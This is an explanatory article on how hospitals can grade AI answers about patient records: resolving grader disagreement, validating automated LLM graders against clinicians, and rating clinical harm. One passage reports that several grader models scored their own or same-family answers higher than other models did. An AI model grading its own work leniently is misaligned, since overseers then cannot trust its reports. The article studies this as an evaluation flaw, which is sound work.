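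One probable reason is that MACE initially assumes all labels are equally common. Suppose each student gives the right label 60% of the time and otherwise picks by habit, choosing "yes" 90% of the time and "no" and "refutes" 5% each. Two students choose "yes" and one chooses "refutes". If "yes" is right, the probability of this pattern is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.02, or 1.8%. If "refutes" is right, it is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.62, or 8.0%, because students who habitually choose "yes" could easily have missed a contradiction. If "no" is right, it is 0.3%. If all three labels are equally likely beforehand, "refutes" has a 79% probability of being right. If the labels are instead as common as in the students' own judgements (83% "yes", 10% "no" and 7% "refutes"), that probability falls to 27%, and "yes" becomes the most likely label.

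The labels can't show whether 3.6% or 14.0% is nearer the truth. Labels of "yes", "yes" and "refutes" could mean that one student found a contradiction the other two missed, that one student misread the note, or that the students interpreted the overlapping definitions of "yes" and "refutes" differently. Each rule favours one of these explanations by assumption, and the true figure could lie between the two percentages or outside them.

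Statistical checks for shared errors don't solve this. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated about half a million data sets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. It then fitted a model that assumed independent errors, as Dawid and Skene's method does. A common check identified the right pair of tests 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged the other pair 64.9% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate how many sick patients the linked tests detected.

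The models can still be useful despite this. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. By analogy, a model may well give more accurate results than accepting a senior doctor's grades without question. But the direct way to choose between 3.6% and 14.0% is to have clinicians reread a sample of the disputed answers against the notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman did not do this, but they suggest that practising clinicians could, and they expect some disagreement to remain.

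Their main purpose was to rank systems, and the rule mattered less for that. The rankings from MACE and from summed scores correlated at 0.94, on a scale from −1 to 1, for whether answers addressed the question. The weakest correlation was 0.69, for use of general knowledge. A hospital choosing between two tools might reach the same decision under either rule, but the two rules would give very different estimates of how often its tool contradicts the record.

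### One final label or the spread of judgements

Some researchers think graders' disagreements should stay in the data. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that a single "correct" label makes a model that agreed with a minority of physicians look wrong. Moll and colleagues' results support this argument. Their system's answers differed from the agreed reference answers on 115 questions. The senior haematologist judged that both answers were defensible in 39 of these cases and that the reference answer was wrong in 11. Counting every difference as a system error would therefore have been wrong or debatable in more than two-fifths of cases.

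Matheson and colleagues propose an IRR-indexed loss, which trains a model differently depending on how closely human graders agree on a question (IRR stands for inter-rater reliability). Where graders agree closely, training should push the model to read more carefully and reconcile its sources. Where graders often disagree, the training target should be a range of defensible answers with a probability for each, because insisting on one answer rewards confident guessing. Matheson and colleagues suggest using human agreement to guide evaluation in the same way.

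However, graders also disagree about questions with one right answer. If three independent graders are each right 85% of the time, they will split on 38% of answers through error alone. A model trained to match that spread would learn to reproduce their mistakes. The proposal also requires agreement figures for each question, which Matheson and colleagues did not record. Small panels also give little idea of how a larger group would divide. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement is nearly always one against one.

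A hospital also has to decide whether to switch the tool on, repair it or withdraw it, and a doctor about to operate needs to know whether the patient takes apixaban. For these decisions, someone has to set a final label, which they can usually do from the patient's record. The haematologist in Moll and colleagues' study resolved 143 of 174 disagreements.

The best compromise seems to be keeping every original label, checking the record, and then marking each answer as correct, incorrect or unresolved. An answer that fits one of two accepted readings counts as correct. Disagreement between graders is most informative after this check, because what remains is more likely to reflect real ambiguity. Suppose 160 of 200 answers are correct, 20 are incorrect and 20 stay unresolved. The hospital can report an accuracy of 80% to 90%, and decide in advance that the lower figure must meet its passing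 threshold. Dropping the unresolved answers would give 89% but leave out the most difficult questions.

### A procedure for a hospital team

Hospitals already use similar steps when they review records for harm to patients. One study quoted in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, checked differences between nurses' and physicians' judgements and sent them to an expert reviewer where necessary. For AI answers, a team could proceed as follows:

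1. Save each grader's label, reasons and cited lines before anyone discusses the answer.
2. Have a coordinator who didn't grade the answer look for slips and sort the disagreement by cause.
3. Show both graders all the cited lines, without names, and have each grade again alone.
4. If they still disagree about what the record says, let them discuss it, with the less senior grader speaking first.
5. Send medical disputes to a specialist, who reads the record and chooses a label before seeing the others.
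6. If the dispute is about a threshold, change the instruction and regrade all the answers it affects, including those on which the graders agreed.
7. Mix a random sample of undisputed answers into the specialist's pile without marking them, to look for errors that everyone missed.
8. Use a majority vote or a statistical model only when there are too many disputes to review. Choose the rule before seeing the results, and report how another rule would change them.

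For each disputed answer, the team should record:

- the question, the full answer, the version of the tool, and the date and documents used for grading
- every original label, with the grader's profession, reasons and cited lines
- the cause of the disagreement, or "unknown"
- who settled it, by what method, and whether they had seen the earlier labels
- the final status and the passage or rule that decided it
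- any remaining objection, in the dissenting grader's own words
- any change to the reference answer or the instruction, and which other answers the team regraded as a result

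## Checking automated graders against clinicians

Careful grading takes more clinician time than most hospitals can spare. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians needed ten minutes to grade one summary of a patient's record, while the OpenAI model o3-mini did it in 22 seconds for about 5 cents. At ten minutes per answer, grading one answer from each of the roughly 23,000 sessions in ChatEHR's first three months would take clinicians more than 3,800 hours, and most results would arrive long after doctors had acted on the answers. Hospitals and researchers are therefore turning to *automated graders*, language models that grade another model's answers.

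### How an automated grader works

The grading model's prompt contains the question, the answer, the criteria, and either a reference answer or passages from the record. The model returns a label, sometimes with a reason. For MedQADE, the set of German exam-style questions, Philipp and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as they gave the physicians, including the worked examples. Each prompt contained five answers to one question, and the model had to judge each answer separately. Software limited the model's replies to "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain".

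Automated graders, like human ones, can only catch errors that show up in the material they receive. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in 416 logs of AI agents that were carrying out tasks with patient records rather than answering questions about them. Six open models then graded the logs. When they saw only an agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did much better when they also saw what the record system had returned. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported clinical values, perhaps because it made a wrong value look plausible. A hospital should give its grader the record passages and be wary of including the tool's explanation of its answer.

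### Comparing the grader with another clinician

Clinicians disagree with each other, so no automated grader can agree with all of them. If each clinician labels 85% of answers correctly, even a perfect grader will agree with any one of them only 85% of the time. A fair test is whether the grader agrees with a clinician as often as another clinician would.

Many studies, including the VeriFact study, compare a grader's agreement with the clinicians' majority or settled label to the agreement between pairs of clinicians, which makes the grader look better than it should. If the grader and the clinicians are each right 85% of the time and err independently, two clinicians will agree on 74.5% of answers, but the grader will match the majority of three on 81%. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* makes this kind of comparison for patient-record questions. Its automated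 grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.911, which the paper describes as far above the agreement between physicians. Part of that margin comes from using the majority vote, though the grader may well be good.

Researchers measure how well each clinician agrees with the others by setting aside that clinician's labels and comparing them with the majority label of the rest. They average the results across all clinicians and can then compare that average with the automated grader's agreement with the majority.

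An automated grader's agreement rate can change a great deal depending on which expert judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which automated graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One grader matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%.

### Nine automated graders on exam-style answers

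Philipp and colleagues used the leave-one-out method on the 200 MedQADE questions that all ten physicians graded, comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine. Kappa averaged 0.709 in these comparisons and 0.612 between pairs of physicians. The automated graders ran in February and March 2026. In the table, kappa and agreement cover the 200 questions, and the last column covers all 3,800.

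| Grader | Kappa with the majority | Agreement | Answers on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out physician | 0.709 | 88.3% | Rises with difficulty |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | None |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% | 0.11% |
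| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 4.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 6.41% |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched a physician, though its confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.75, so it could be noticeably worse. Most of the graders were small models, and nearly all ran with little or no reasoning, so today's stronger models may do better. Combining models helped very little. The best group of five had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose that group using the same 200 questions used to score it.

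The automated graders also rarely abstained from judging an answer. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two best never did. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A hospital therefore can't count on an automated grader to pass difficult answers to a clinician and needs another rule, such as sending every question that calls for clinical interpretation to a person.

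### Grading their own answers

Five of the nine models had also written the answers. Philipp and colleagues compared the grades each gave its own answers with those given by models from other families. Four of the five graded their own answers higher, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B graded its own 4.4 points lower. Models also gave higher grades to answers from another model in the same family in five of six comparisons.

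These differences are large enough to change a ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-5 Nano by 9.4 points on the physicians' labels. However, the method doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency, because a model that grades every answer leniently will also grade its own leniently. Separating the two would require checking whether each model graded its own answers more leniently than it graded other models' answers. Self-preference also isn't universal. Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o often graded its own summaries more harshly than another model did.

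### The Mayo Clinic message study

Using a grader from a different company won't help if automated graders prefer AI writing in general. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Mayo Clinic group that tested the prostate cancer chatbot, suggests that they might. The group tested a GPT-4 tool that reads a patient's record and drafts a reply to the patient's message. They had it answer 157 messages that prostate cancer patients had sent between 2022 and 2024, each of which already had a real reply from the care team.

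Three clinicians graded all 314 replies from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, without knowing who had written them. A fourth clinician reviewed 41 replies whose grades differed widely, and a fifth reviewed two more. The researchers then gave four models, all now outdated, the same criteria and access to the records.

The clinicians rated the care team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the tool's higher only for empathy. They also judged that more of the tool's replies needed major editing or were unusable. Three of the automated graders preferred the tool's replies overall, as these average totals out of 20 show:

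| Automated grader | Tool's replies | Care team's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 |

The paper reports conflicting results for the fourth grader, GPT-4. According to the text, GPT-4 also rated the tool's replies above the care team's, but a figure caption gives an average of 17.7 for the tool and 19.45 for the care team.

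Hao and colleagues think the models favoured polished, structured text that resembled their own. This is plausible, since Gemini and Llama did not write any of the replies and still scored the tool's about 1.9 points higher. Another possible reason is that the care team sometimes dealt with the most urgent point and asked the patient to phone. A model may grade such replies as incomplete, although a clinician knows that the phone call will cover the rest.

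The agreement statistics are weaker evidence of bias. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 to 0.81 among the clinicians but only 0.07 to 0.18 among the automated graders, whose intraclass correlation was 0.67 to 0.82. Hao and colleagues take this contrast as a sign of bias towards AI text, but the intraclass correlation would be higher than alpha even without bias. Alpha falls when graders use different parts of the scale, and GPT-4o's totals were about 2.7 points above Gemini's. The intraclass correlation they used ignores such constant differences and applies to the average of all four graders' scores.

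### Automated grading of record summaries

Physicians have checked automated graders more thoroughly on summaries of patient records than on answers to questions. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, seven physicians scored summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The researchers tested the automated graders on 40 summaries that they had not used to develop the prompts. The intraclass correlation between o3-mini's median scores and the physicians' was 0.818, compared with 0.867 among the physicians.

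Those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares two medians and the second describes a panel. In a closer test, the researchers replaced each physician with o3-mini in turn, and the panel's agreement did not change significantly. This is encouraging, although replacing one of seven members can have only a limited effect on the panel's agreement. When o3-mini differed from the physicians, it usually scored one point higher than they did. The researchers, some of whom work for the record-system company Epic, caution that medical question answering needs separate validation.

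Having several copies of o3-mini discuss a summary lowered the correlation to 0.768. In one case, the group's final score for organisation was 5 out of 5, while the physicians' median was 3. A single copy of o3-mini also scored the summary 3, after flagging a statement that was out of sequence.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) covers a narrower task, checking whether a summary contains particular facts. The combined labels of ten models, called a *jury*, had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, compared with a baseline of 0.67 for a single physician. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the jury was at least about as good as one physician, but not clearly better.

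Automated graders are weaker at judging omissions. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of answers to general health questions. Five open models matched the clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether content was missing. One model matched only 13% of the time on missing content. An automated grader therefore needs the list of essential facts at least as much as a human does.

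### What MedHELM's comparison supports

Stanford's MedHELM is a large collection of medical tests for language models. A jury of three models scores free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the jury with clinicians on 56 outputs (31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions). The table gives intraclass correlations, with a simple word-overlap measure for comparison.

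| Outputs | Jury with clinicians | Clinicians with each other | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.361 |
| Clinical notes | 0.305 | 0.458 | 0.445 |
| Patients' questions | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.343 |

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the published version, reports that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. The evidence for this is thin. The jury's overall figure has a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69, and on clinical notes it did worse than both the clinicians and the word count. MedHELM also uses the jury to score answers to the MedAlign questions about patient records, but the clinician check didn't include any of those answers.

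### High agreement and missed dangers

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an automated grader agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to questions from surgical patients, with a kappa of 0.852. A grader can score this high and still miss most of the dangerous errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 20 of those are dangerous. If a grader passes all 800 good answers and catches all 180 harmless errors but only 5 of the dangerous ones, it misses three-quarters of the dangerous answers. It still agrees with clinicians on 98.5% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.95.

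Published studies have found smaller gaps of this kind. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, the automated grader agreed with the physicians on 100% of correct answers, but on only 83% of omissions and 73% of hallucinations. Some of those disagreements may be about the type of error rather than whether there was one. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six open models on German clinical documents and found that they missed 10.2% of clinical errors.

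An automated grader can also flag far too many safe answers as unsafe. In a sample of 120 answers in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the clinicians' majority labelled 6.7% unsafe, while the automated grader labelled 44% unsafe. The grader caught every unsafe answer, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Its true detection rate is uncertain because the sample had only eight unsafe answers. A grader that misses 30% of unsafe answers would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

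### Good rankings from unreliable grades

An automated grader can rank tools correctly even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Suppose one tool is right 85% of the time and another 75%, and the grader randomly mislabels one answer in five. The tools will score about 71% and 65%. With 1,000 answers from each, the better tool will almost certainly rank first, although both scores are too low.

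Soni and Demner-Fushman found that medical students often disagreed about whether an answer addressed the question, but a ranking of the 28 systems from one student's label per answer correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from all three students. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the single label was one of the three. The best text-similarity measure, which compared the meaning of the systems' answers with that of the clinicians' answers, reached 0.56, so it put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order as the students' ranking.

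Averaging scores over many answers only reduces random errors. If a grader consistently favours one tool's style, a larger sample won't remove that bias and will make the wrong ranking look more certain. Even an accurate ranking of tools doesn't help a doctor judge a particular answer.

### A validation plan

Before relying on an automated grader, a hospital could test it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the tool's answers, then add answers with errors. Find the extra errors by choosing difficult questions or by planting mistakes in good answers. Don't select answers that the automated grader has flagged, because that leaves out the errors it misses.
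2. Include at least 60 dangerous errors, such as wrong doses and missed allergies. A grader that misses 5% of such errors has only about a 5% chance of catching all 60.
3. Have at least three clinicians grade every answer independently against the record, then settle their disagreements. Keep some of the answers aside until the grader's prompt is final.
4. Compare the grader's average agreement with each clinician with the clinicians' average agreement with each other. With four or more clinicians, the leave-one-out method also works.
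5. Make agreement on "incorrect" the main result, and count missed errors separately by type and by danger. Use only the random sample to estimate how many flags are right, because the added errors would make that share look too high.
6. Check disagreements against the record before blaming the grader. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o grader that noticed drugs wrongly included in an answer about asthma, which human reviewers had missed.
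7. Repeat the test with fresh answers whenever the tool's model, the grader's model or the grader's prompt changes. Request a fixed version of the grader. Philipp and colleagues reached Gemini 3 Flash through a name that means "the latest Flash model", and a hospital that did the same could get a different grader without noticing.

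## What a correct or incorrect label leaves out about harm

An accuracy figure counts every wrong answer equally. A misdated eye test and an omitted drug allergy each count as one error, although only the omitted allergy could kill a patient. An answer labelled "correct" can also be harmful. The table gives an invented example of each combination of correctness and harm.

| Label | Unlikely to cause harm | Could cause harm |
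|---|---|---|
| Correct | A doctor asks which blood thinner a patient takes, and the tool correctly names apixaban. | A doctor about to prescribe trimethoprim asks for the patient's medications. The tool lists them all accurately but doesn't mention the severe rash that trimethoprim caused last month. |
| Incorrect | The tool dates a routine clinic visit 4 May instead of 5 May, and no decision depends on the date. | The tool names warfarin, although apixaban has replaced it. The doctor renews the warfarin, and the patient takes two blood thinners. |

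An accurate medication list that omits the patient's rash counts as correct when the question is about medications, because the reference answer would probably list only medications as essential facts. If the people who wrote the reference answer had known why the doctor was asking, they would have included the rash, but graders usually see only the question. Errors in the record can also make a "correct" answer harmful. For example, if a tool repeats a false penicillin allergy from the record, a surgeon may choose a less suitable antibiotic.

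Physicians score correctness and safety differently when they have a scale for each. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, notes written by a 2024 language model system averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness but 4.06 for patient safety. Notes written by physicians averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.50 for safety. Missing information probably explains part of the gap between correctness and safety, since both kinds of notes also scored lower for completeness (4.00 for the model's and 4.16 for the physicians') than for correctness.

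### Two tools that are both 95% correct

Suppose two tools each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. Tool A writes tidy answers, and its dangerous errors are mostly omissions, such as a drug missing from a list. Tool B sometimes mixes in pages from another patient's record, so it may report a prostate operation for a woman.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 950 | 950 |
| Errors that would not affect care | 40 | 30 |
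| Errors that could seriously harm a patient | 10 | 20 |
| Share of these dangerous errors that clinicians notice | 20% | 90% |
| Dangerous errors that nobody notices | 8 | 2 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two tools. Tool A makes half as many dangerous errors as the other tool, so it looks safer on severity alone, but the clinician misses four times as many of its dangerous errors.

Tool B's advantage lasts only while clinicians keep checking. If they become busy or start to trust the tools, and so notice half as many errors, Tool A's unnoticed dangerous errors rise from 8 to 9, while Tool B's rise from 2 to 11. The share of errors that clinicians notice depends on their habits as well as on the errors, so a hospital can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

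### The Stanford test of 2023

An early test of ChatGPT's models shows how much "safe" and "correct" can differ. *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes preliminary results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. The researchers took 64 questions that doctors had sent to a Stanford consultation service, whose experts answered them by analysing the records of many patients. One asked whether blood glucose peaks differently in adults prescribed ibuprofen and adults prescribed acetaminophen. The questions were about groups of patients rather than an individual patient's record.

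Twelve clinicians compared the models' answers with the experts'. They first judged whether anything in an answer was "so incorrect as to cause patient harm", then whether the answer resembled the experts' answer and "would lead me to the same action". The third row shows the share that disagreed, calculated by subtraction.

| Clinicians' judgement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 91% | 93% |
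| Agreed with the known answer | 21% | 41% |
| Disagreed with the known answer | 52% | 30% |
| Unable to assess agreement | 27% | 29% |

Graders judged at least 43% of GPT-3.5's answers and 23% of GPT-4's to be safe even though the answers disagreed with the experts. These minimums assume that every unsafe answer also disagreed with the experts. A vague answer can easily be judged safe. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the ibuprofen question twice, it replied once that there was no significant difference and once that the evidence was limited, and it advised monitoring both times. Neither reply would be likely to hurt anyone, but a doctor would learn little from them.

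The wording of the questions also affected the results. The second question combined two things, so a clinician might disagree because the answer looked different, even if it led to the same action. Most of the answers judged harmful were labeled that way because they cited sources that didn't exist, which another team might have recorded as a citation error.

### OpenAI's figure of 99.1%

OpenAI's September 2026 safety figure comes from physicians' ratings of ChatGPT's work with connected patient records in 27 clinical uses, such as preparing for a visit, reviewing medications and summarising a patient for a handoff. Of 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe". Allowing for rounding, between 38 and 41 were not.

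The figure is good evidence that physicians who reviewed this kind of work rarely saw anything they considered unsafe. It comes from tasks that resemble daily practice, so it is more relevant to a hospital than an exam score. But OpenAI's announcement omits most of the information needed to estimate risk from it.

OpenAI doesn't define "safe" in its announcement. Under the Stanford wording, a useless answer is safe as long as nothing in it is badly wrong. Under a stricter definition, an answer that omits a relevant allergy is unsafe even if every sentence is true. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the physicians searched the full record. If they read only the answers, they could have spotted a dangerous recommendation but not a missing allergy.

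The 4,363 are ratings, not responses, so the share of responses called unsafe also depends on how many physicians rated each one. If three physicians rated every response, there would be about 1,454 responses. The 39 unsafe ratings could then come from as few as 13 responses (0.9%), if all three physicians agreed each time, or as many as 39 (2.7%), if only one physician called each response unsafe. In the second case, a hospital would want to look at all 39, since the physician who called a response unsafe may have noticed something that the others missed.

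The 39 unsafe ratings may also be concentrated in one use. The 27 uses averaged 162 ratings each. If all 39 came from a medication review with that many ratings, 24% of its ratings would be unsafe, although 99.1% of ratings overall would still be safe. That is an extreme case, but only a breakdown by use could rule it out. The ratings are not broken down by severity either, so all 39 could concern trivial risks, or several could concern potentially fatal ones.

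OpenAI tested accuracy separately, using clinical questions based on large US healthcare datasets. Physicians rated more than 93% of responses "good" or better for each of five data sources. These questions differed from those in the safety test, so the two results don't show how many safe answers were inaccurate.

### How CREOLA grades severity

The fullest published attempt to grade the severity of a model's errors concerns consultation notes, not answers to questions about patient records. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe CREOLA, a platform on which doctors compare each note with a transcript of the consultation. The study used mock primary care consultations and a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. It ran 18 experiments, most of which tested a different prompt or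 workflow, and produced 25 notes in each, for a total of 450.

The grading went as follows:

1. Two doctors checked every sentence of the note and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it.
2. They checked every sentence of the transcript and marked it as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note.
3. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise.
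4. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements.
5. For major errors, the researchers estimated the worst likely harm on a five-level scale, from inconvenience to the deaths of several patients.
6. They rated how often the error occurred, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and combined the two ratings into a risk score.

Fifty doctors took part, each after passing a short test on the method. The results were:

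| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But omissions were so much more common that a typical note had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that wants to prevent harm would do better to start with the omissions.

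The 3.45% also looks smaller than it should because its denominator includes every sentence spoken in the consultation, and many of those, such as greetings, don't belong in a note. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly or added together.

Both percentages average good prompts with bad ones, so neither describes a tool that anyone would use. One experiment, in which the model listed the facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Of the two best prompts, one gave 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other gave 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the team developed these prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same small set of consultations, so they may do worse on new ones.

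For comparison, one experiment used notes that clinicians had written. These had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, and two of them scored the harm. They don't report how often the two doctors agreed on whether there was an error or whether it was major. The sample was also too small to support a likelihood rating of "very low". An error in one of 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so a team could choose "very low" only for an error it had never seen, and 25 notes are too few to establish that an error occurs less than 1% of the time.

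### The hazard method in England's NHS

CREOLA's scales for harm and likelihood use the same wording as those of the National Health Service in England, which has had safety standards for health software since 2009. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their software. Both require a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a senior registered clinician trained in managing risk.

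The method starts from what could go wrong, whereas a grader starts from a finished answer. The team goes through each function of the software and asks "what if" questions, such as "What if the tool missed an allergy?" It records each hazard in a *hazard log*, along with the possible effect on patients, the measures to prevent or limit it, and the remaining risk. The team then presents the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe to release.

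NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers AI tools that listen to consultations and draft notes. It lists hazards such as missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed output. A tool that answers questions about patient records could pose all three of these hazards.

The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a technical standard for exchanging patient data, includes a matrix that combines likelihood and consequence into a risk rating from 1 to 5.

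| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A "minor" consequence is inconvenience or a small, short-lived injury to one patient. "Considerable" includes a severe injury from which one patient should soon recover. "Major" includes the death or permanent disability of one patient, and "catastrophic" means the same for several patients. A risk of 5 is unacceptable, and the team must eliminate or reduce a risk of 4. A risk of 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a risk of 2 only if the cost of reducing it would outweigh the benefit. A risk of 1 needs no action.

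A tool might report "no allergies documented" when a note records a drug allergy. A doctor could then prescribe that drug and the patient could die, so the consequence is major. If the team considers the likelihood low, the rating is 3. The team could then have the software show the hospital's own allergy list beside every answer about drugs. If that makes the likelihood very low, the rating falls to 2.

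This assumes that the error affects one patient. If a fault in the retrieval software hides every patient's allergy notes, several people could die before anyone finds it. The consequence would then be catastrophic, and the same two likelihoods would give ratings of 4 and 3. A grader who sees one bad answer can't tell whether the fault behind it affects one patient or many, which is a good reason to trace the cause of every serious error.

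The likelihood categories are the weakest part of the method, because they are defined in words. "Very low" means a "negligible or nearly negligible possibility", with no indication of whether that is per answer or per year, so a team has to choose the unit before it rates anything. Suppose one answer in 10,000 leads to a permanent disability. Per answer, that is a very low likelihood and the rating is 2. But staff at Stanford had about 23,000 sessions with ChatEHR in its first three months. At one answer per session, a hospital with that much use would expect about nine such injuries a year, which makes the likelihood very high and the rating 5.

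The standards date from before hospitals used language models. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) is still the current version of DCB0160. NHS England acknowledges in the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the two standards don't adequately address AI, and a public consultation on changing them closed on 11 September 2026. Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, and newer laws will probably let future versions bind them more strictly.

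### Adding a score for detectability

The NHS matrix has no separate score for how easily a clinician would notice an error, so a team has to allow for this when it chooses the likelihood. An older engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) does score it separately. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to discharge summaries. Eight experts listed 14 ways a summary can fail, and reviewers rated failures on five-point scales for frequency, severity and ease of detection. The researchers tested the method on 36 summaries written by the open model GPT-OSS 120B for four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

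Reviewers agreed more in the second round than in the first, and by the end their agreement on severity and detectability was good. This suggests clinicians can learn to apply such scales consistently, although four patients can't provide much variety. Agreement also doesn't show that the detectability scores are right. An expert looking for errors may rate an error as obvious even though a tired doctor would accept it at the end of a shift. A hospital could check the scores by planting errors in practice answers and counting how many of those errors clinicians catch.

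Engineers often multiply the three scores, which can give a dangerous error the same total as a much less serious one. A fatal error that is rare but hard to notice might score 5 × 1 × 4 = 20, while a modest error that is frequent and fairly easy to notice can score 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. It is therefore safer to review every potentially fatal error, whatever its total. The team should also check the direction of each scale, because if the detectability scale were reversed, a trivial error that is constant and easy to notice could score 1 × 5 × 4 = 20.

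Average harm ratings can also hide serious errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, on summarising 100 emergency visits. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a hospital also needs to know how bad the worst ones were.

### How well clinicians agree about harm

Clinicians who grade harm have to imagine what somebody would do with an answer, so they are likely to disagree more about harm than about whether the record supports the answer. The evidence for this is mixed. In Hao and colleagues' study, graders agreed less on the safety of the prostate cancer chatbot's answers than on their correctness, but in Yu and colleagues' study, the five clinicians agreed closely on the safety of answers about kidney disease.

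The most detailed results come from mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and model-generated users, many of them at risk of suicide. The study used no patient records. Six licensed clinicians took part, with three grading each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The labels ranged from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", with a middle label for behaviour that was less than ideal but unlikely to hurt anyone. A separate label covered conversations with no sign of suicide risk.

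Agreement between the clinicians was high for judgements of this kind (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77), and all three agreed on 336 of the 450 items. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 229 times. In the most common type of disagreement, with 63 cases, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". When one clinician saw a high potential for harm, a colleague called the same behaviour best practice about 10% of the time.

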